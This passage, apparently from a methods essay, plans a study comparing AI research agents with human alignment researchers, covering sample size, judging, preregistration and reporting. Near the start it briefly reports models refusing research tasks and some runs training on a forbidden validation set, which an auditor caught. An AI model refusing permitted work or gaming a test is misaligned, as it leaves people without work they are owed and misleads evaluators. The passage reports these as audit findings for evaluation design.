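Jaffe and Sherburn treated refusals as missing data instead. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each refused one of the eight tasks, and comparing every model on the other seven barely changed either result. Excluding refusals is reasonable for measuring research taste, but a laboratory gets no research from an agent that refuses a project. Refusals may also be common in alignment research, where the work can involve writing harmful prompts. The laboratory therefore reports the result both with refusals counted as failures and with them excluded.

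Scoring researchers who drop out as zero is riskier, because it makes it easier for the agent to pass. If four of 48 researchers leave with nothing to score, and the others average 0.6, the human average falls by 0.05, which is a fifth of the margin. The laboratory should claim non-inferiority only if the result also holds with those four excluded.

To find invalid attempts, the laboratory can copy TasteVal's audit. An AI auditor read the full record of each run and flagged suspicious submissions, and people confirmed each flag. A third of the invalid submissions involved training on the validation set, which every task forbade. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the leading models. People can break rules too, so the laboratory audits the researchers' attempts the same way.

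### How many tasks and researchers

Each researcher does one task, so this is a nested design. With K tasks, r researchers on each and n agent runs on each, the variance of the estimated gap is

variance = [σ²_D + (σ²_R + σ²_E)/r + σ²_run/n] ÷ K

The laboratory uses the standard deviations from the earlier worked example: 0.3 for how the gap varies between tasks, 0.2 for researcher skill, 0.3 for researcher-by-task variation and noise, and 0.2 for agent runs. With two researchers and four runs per task,

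variance = [0.09 + (0.04 + 0.09)/2 + 0.04/4] ÷ K = 0.165 ÷ K

The next step is to work out how small this has to be. To pass with a one-sided error of 5%, the estimated gap must be at least 1.645 standard errors above −0.25. Suppose the agent and the researchers are in truth equally good, so that the estimate varies around zero. It will clear that bar 80% of the time if the bar is 0.842 standard errors below zero. The distance from −0.25 to zero must therefore be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors, which gives

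standard error = 0.25 ÷ 2.487 = 0.1005, or a variance of 0.0101

K = 0.165 ÷ 0.0101 = 16.3

The laboratory needs 17 tasks and 34 researchers, two per task. Using four researchers per task reduces the bracketed term to 0.1325 and the number of tasks to 14, but raises the number of researchers to 56.

| Researchers per task | Tasks | Human attempts | Cost of human attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 23 | $210,000 |
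| 2 | 17 | 34 | $310,000 |
| 4 | 14 | 56 | $511,000 |

The costs use TasteVal's average of $9,123 per expert attempt, which includes computing and pay at $119 an hour. That average may be too high for this study, because pay for 40 hours of work and two days of reading would be about $6,700 at the same hourly rate. But people who dislike working without current AI tools may ask for more than $119 an hour.

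Assigning one researcher per task is the cheapest option, even after counting the cost of building the extra tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours designing and building each of their tasks, which would cost $3,600 at the experts' rate. The laboratory still pays for two researchers per task, because with only one, a single dropout can leave a task with no human score, and the laboratory can't see how much researchers on the same task differ.

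The required sample size is very sensitive to the assumption that the agent and the researchers perform equally well. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* points out that it depends on the margin plus the new method's true lead. If the agent is actually 0.10 worse than the researchers, the true difference is only 0.15 from the margin, and the laboratory needs 46 tasks and 92 researchers. If the agent is 0.10 better, nine tasks and 18 researchers are enough. A developer confident in its agent will be tempted to plan for the second case.

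The 5% error rate is also lenient. The worked non-inferiority example in *Multireader sample size program* uses 2.5%, which would raise the number of tasks here from 17 to 21.

### Adding the judges

The calculation so far treats scores as if a program produced them, but judges add noise. The NeurIPS experiments suggested that about half of the variation in one reviewer's scores is subjective. If that holds here, the variance of a judge's noise is about 0.13, the same as the variance of real differences between papers by two researchers on the same task.

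Averaging three judges' scores cuts this to 0.13 ÷ 3 = 0.043 per paper. Each task has two human papers and four agent papers, so the bracket grows by 0.043/2 + 0.043/4 = 0.0325, from 0.165 to 0.1975. The laboratory now needs 20 tasks, or 26 with only one judge per paper.

This assumes that judges' errors are independent. If the same three people read everything, their shared liking or dislike for the agent's style affects every task in the same direction. If this preference has a standard deviation of 0.1 across judges, using three judges would add 0.1² ÷ 3 = 0.0033 to the variance, a third of the 0.0101 allowed. Adding tasks would not reduce this, so each task has a different panel.

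Two smaller adjustments remain. The multiplier of 1.645 is slightly too small, because the laboratory has to estimate the variation from the study's own tasks. And a few tasks may turn out to be unsound.

| What the plan allows for | Tasks | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The four original sources of variation | 17 | 34 |
| Also estimating the variation from the study | 18 | 36 |
| Also noise from three judges per paper | 21 | 42 |
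| Also losing up to three tasks | 24 | 48 |

The final plan has 48 human papers and 96 agent papers, each reviewed by three judges, for a total of 432 reviews. If each review takes two days, the reviews will take 864 working days and cost about $820,000. The 48 human attempts will take 240 days and cost $438,000. The agent's runs would add $27,000 at TasteVal's $282 each, or $288,000 if every run used its full allowance.

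The laboratory can save money by letting software trace the numbers in each paper, so that a review takes half a day. Judging an agent run costs more than producing one, so the laboratory could also send the judges only two of the four agent runs on each task, picked at random. The study would then need about 23 sound tasks instead of 21, but 27% fewer reviews.

### The analysis

For each task, the laboratory subtracts the average score of the two researchers from the average score of the four agent runs. It then averages the 24 differences and divides their standard deviation by √24 to get the standard error. No researcher does more than one task, so the variation among the 24 differences already includes the luck of which researchers took part, and the laboratory doesn't need a more complicated model.

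Suppose the average difference across the 24 tasks is −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The standard error is 0.09 and the multiplier is 1.71, so the lower bound is −0.04 − 1.71 × 0.09 = −0.19. This is above −0.25, so the agent passes. If the average had been −0.12, the lower bound would have been −0.27, and the laboratory could not have claimed non-inferiority.

Two checks could still undermine a pass. The first is for assay sensitivity, the study's ability to detect a real difference in quality. The judges also read papers by a much older model on six of the tasks, and those papers should score clearly below the researchers'. The second is the blinding index, which measures how well judges can tell who wrote a paper. If the index is 0.5 and judges add 0.1 to any paper they believe an AI wrote, that bias alone gives the agent a 0.05 advantage.

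### A real plan

Fu and colleagues did a similar calculation for AI-REACT. They estimated that 30 readers and at least 135 scans (82 with urgent findings and 53 without) would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC between reading with and without the software. They assumed an average AUC of 0.75 and took the variation within and between readers from earlier studies. Because those assumptions were uncertain, they raised the number of scans to 150, including 90 with urgent findings.

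*Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* (Novak, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the study with thirty readers. That is a lot for such a study, since 69% of the reader studies that Dendumrongsup and colleagues reviewed had fewer than ten. Every reader read every scan twice, for 9,000 readings in all, which took around 460 hours at about three minutes each. The alignment study's first plan of 34 one-week attempts would take 1,360 hours and produce only 34 human scores.

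This is why the alignment study needs such a wide margin. A margin of 0.05 on its own scale would take about 410 tasks and 820 researchers. (An AUC and a research score aren't the same kind of number, but the difference in feasible precision is real.)

AI-REACT was carefully planned, but its result was inconclusive because the difference in AUC was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). With the software, readers detected 89.8% of the scans with urgent findings, up from 82.8%, but specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. Novak and colleagues conclude that readers became more willing to report a problem, not better at telling which scans had one. The figures are consistent with that conclusion, but the non-significant result doesn't rule out a real improvement.

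The mix of cases also changed after the investigators had chosen them. They had sorted the scans using existing hospital reports, but when neuroradiologists reviewed the scans, the number with urgent findings rose from 90 to 98. That left 52 scans without urgent findings, one fewer than the planned minimum. The laboratory has three spare tasks to allow for similar changes.

### Preregistration

Preregistration means filing the study plan publicly before the results can influence it. AI-REACT registered late. Its entry in the ISRCTN public study registry, *The impact of an AI tool on diagnostic accuracy* (2023), shows that the investigators enrolled their last reader on 4 August 2023 and submitted the entry on 7 September. The entry also contradicts the protocol, giving a four-week gap between the two readings instead of two weeks. A separate statistical plan was added to the record in November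 2025, after the investigators had sent their results to a journal.

The more important inconsistency is in the primary outcome. The protocol names one, the difference in AUC, while the registry entry lists six, which are sensitivity, specificity, two other measures of accuracy, AUC and reading speed. Sensitivity and speed improved significantly and AUC didn't, so whether the study succeeded depends on which document is used to judge it. Novak and colleagues followed the protocol and say plainly in the paper that the main result was not significant, but their abstract gives the changes in sensitivity and specificity and leaves out the change in readers' AUC.

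The laboratory can avoid this by registering one primary outcome, the margin, the rules for failed attempts and the analysis code before any researcher sees a task. It should also register the number of agent runs, so that nobody can leave out bad runs unnoticed. The tasks must stay secret, but the laboratory can publish a cryptographic hash of the task files, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them.

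### A new model arrives halfway through

Recruiting 48 researchers could take months, and the agent may be out of date before the last of them finishes. Switching to a newer model partway through would spoil the comparison. If the old model matched the researchers on the first 12 tasks and the new one beat them by 0.2 on the other 12, the average lead of 0.1 would be wrong for both models.

Medical researchers disagree about how strictly to limit changes to an AI system during a study. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, present DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting the first small tests of medical AI on real patients. They accept that developers may improve a system during such a test if they do so safely and report the changes. They note that some experts think no unplanned change should be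 allowed in a later trial meant to settle whether the system works.

The laboratory finishes the study with the registered model because the study is meant to settle a question. It can then run the newer model on all 24 tasks and report the results as a separate comparison. For that comparison, it must send some of the human papers back to the judges, mixed in with the new ones, so that the judges can't assume every paper is by an AI. It must also check that the newer model hasn't seen the tasks, and it can't claim success just because one of the two models passed.

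A developer may also withdraw the registered model before the runs are complete, so the laboratory runs the agent in rounds. The agent attempts every task once before it attempts any task a second time. If the developer withdrew the model after two of the four rounds, every task would still have two runs, and the standard error would rise by only about 5%.

### What a smaller study can do

Few groups can afford 48 researchers. A small study can still be useful if it asks a question that it can answer.

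A pilot can show whether the tasks fit into a week, whether the instructions make sense and whether judges can tell who wrote what. It also supplies rough standard deviations. *Four-dimensional Computed Tomography Imaging in Primary Hyperparathyroidism*, a non-inferiority study of scans for overactive glands, used a small pilot to calculate that it needed at least nine readers and 30 cases per round, and then recruited 13 readers.

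Such estimates can be far off. With two researchers on each of four tasks, if the measured standard deviation between people on the same task is 0.36, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.22 to 1.03. It is safer to plan for a larger standard deviation than the estimate, or to recalculate the sample size partway through without looking at who is ahead. *Multireader sample size program* also advises against simply planning around the difference seen in a pilot, since the main study may then be too small to detect a smaller difference that still matters.

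A case study can show how an agent fails, as the shadow evaluation did, even if it can't show how agents compare with people. Similarly, Vasey and colleagues say that early medical studies are usually too small to show that a system works, so a comparison group is optional and investigators can concentrate on safety and on how people use the system.

A group that does want a comparison can limit its claim to the tasks it used. The variation in the gap between tasks then drops out of the formula, because the group isn't generalising to other tasks. With two researchers and four runs per task, and before allowing for judges, the bracket falls from 0.165 to 0.075. Eight tasks and 16 researchers are then enough, less than half of what the original plan required. The group could then conclude that the agent is non-inferior to qualified researchers on these eight projects, which is a respectable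 finding as long as the paper's title doesn't present it as a result about alignment research in general.

### What to report

No reporting guideline covers comparisons of research agents with people, but three guidelines for medical AI come close. DECIDE-AI covers early use in clinics. CONSORT-AI covers randomized trials and adds 14 items to the 2010 edition of the general CONSORT checklist (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). The *CONSORT 2025 statement* has since updated the general checklist and added a section on open science. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy and has 18 new or modified items (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*).

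| Item | Guideline | What the laboratory would report |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the AI, and any change during the study | CONSORT-AI | Model, prompt, tools and settings for every run |
| Analysis of the AI's errors, or a reason for not doing one | CONSORT-AI | What went wrong in the agent's worst runs |
| Access to the AI and its code | CONSORT-AI | Whether outsiders can run the same agent |
| Planned sample size and how the investigators chose it | STARD-AI | The calculation, with its assumed standard deviations |
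| Missing and unclear results | STARD-AI | Every refusal, dropout and invalid run |
| Whether the cases resemble those in intended use | STARD-AI | The share of planned projects that could become tasks |
| Whether outputs are stored and open to audit | STARD-AI | Who can inspect the papers, code and logs |
| How users' performance changes with experience | DECIDE-AI | How long researchers took to get used to the set-up |

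The protocol needs to describe the human participants in as much detail as the AI agents, and the STREAM standard's questions about human baselines cover most of that detail. *Multireader sample size program* says investigators should state which populations their conclusions apply to, and notes that they often don't. It also recommends reporting a confidence interval along with the conclusion.

A checklist makes gaps easy to spot, though it doesn't ensure that anyone does the work. One research team's completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has blank spaces for sample size, error analysis, registration, the study protocol, and access to data and code.
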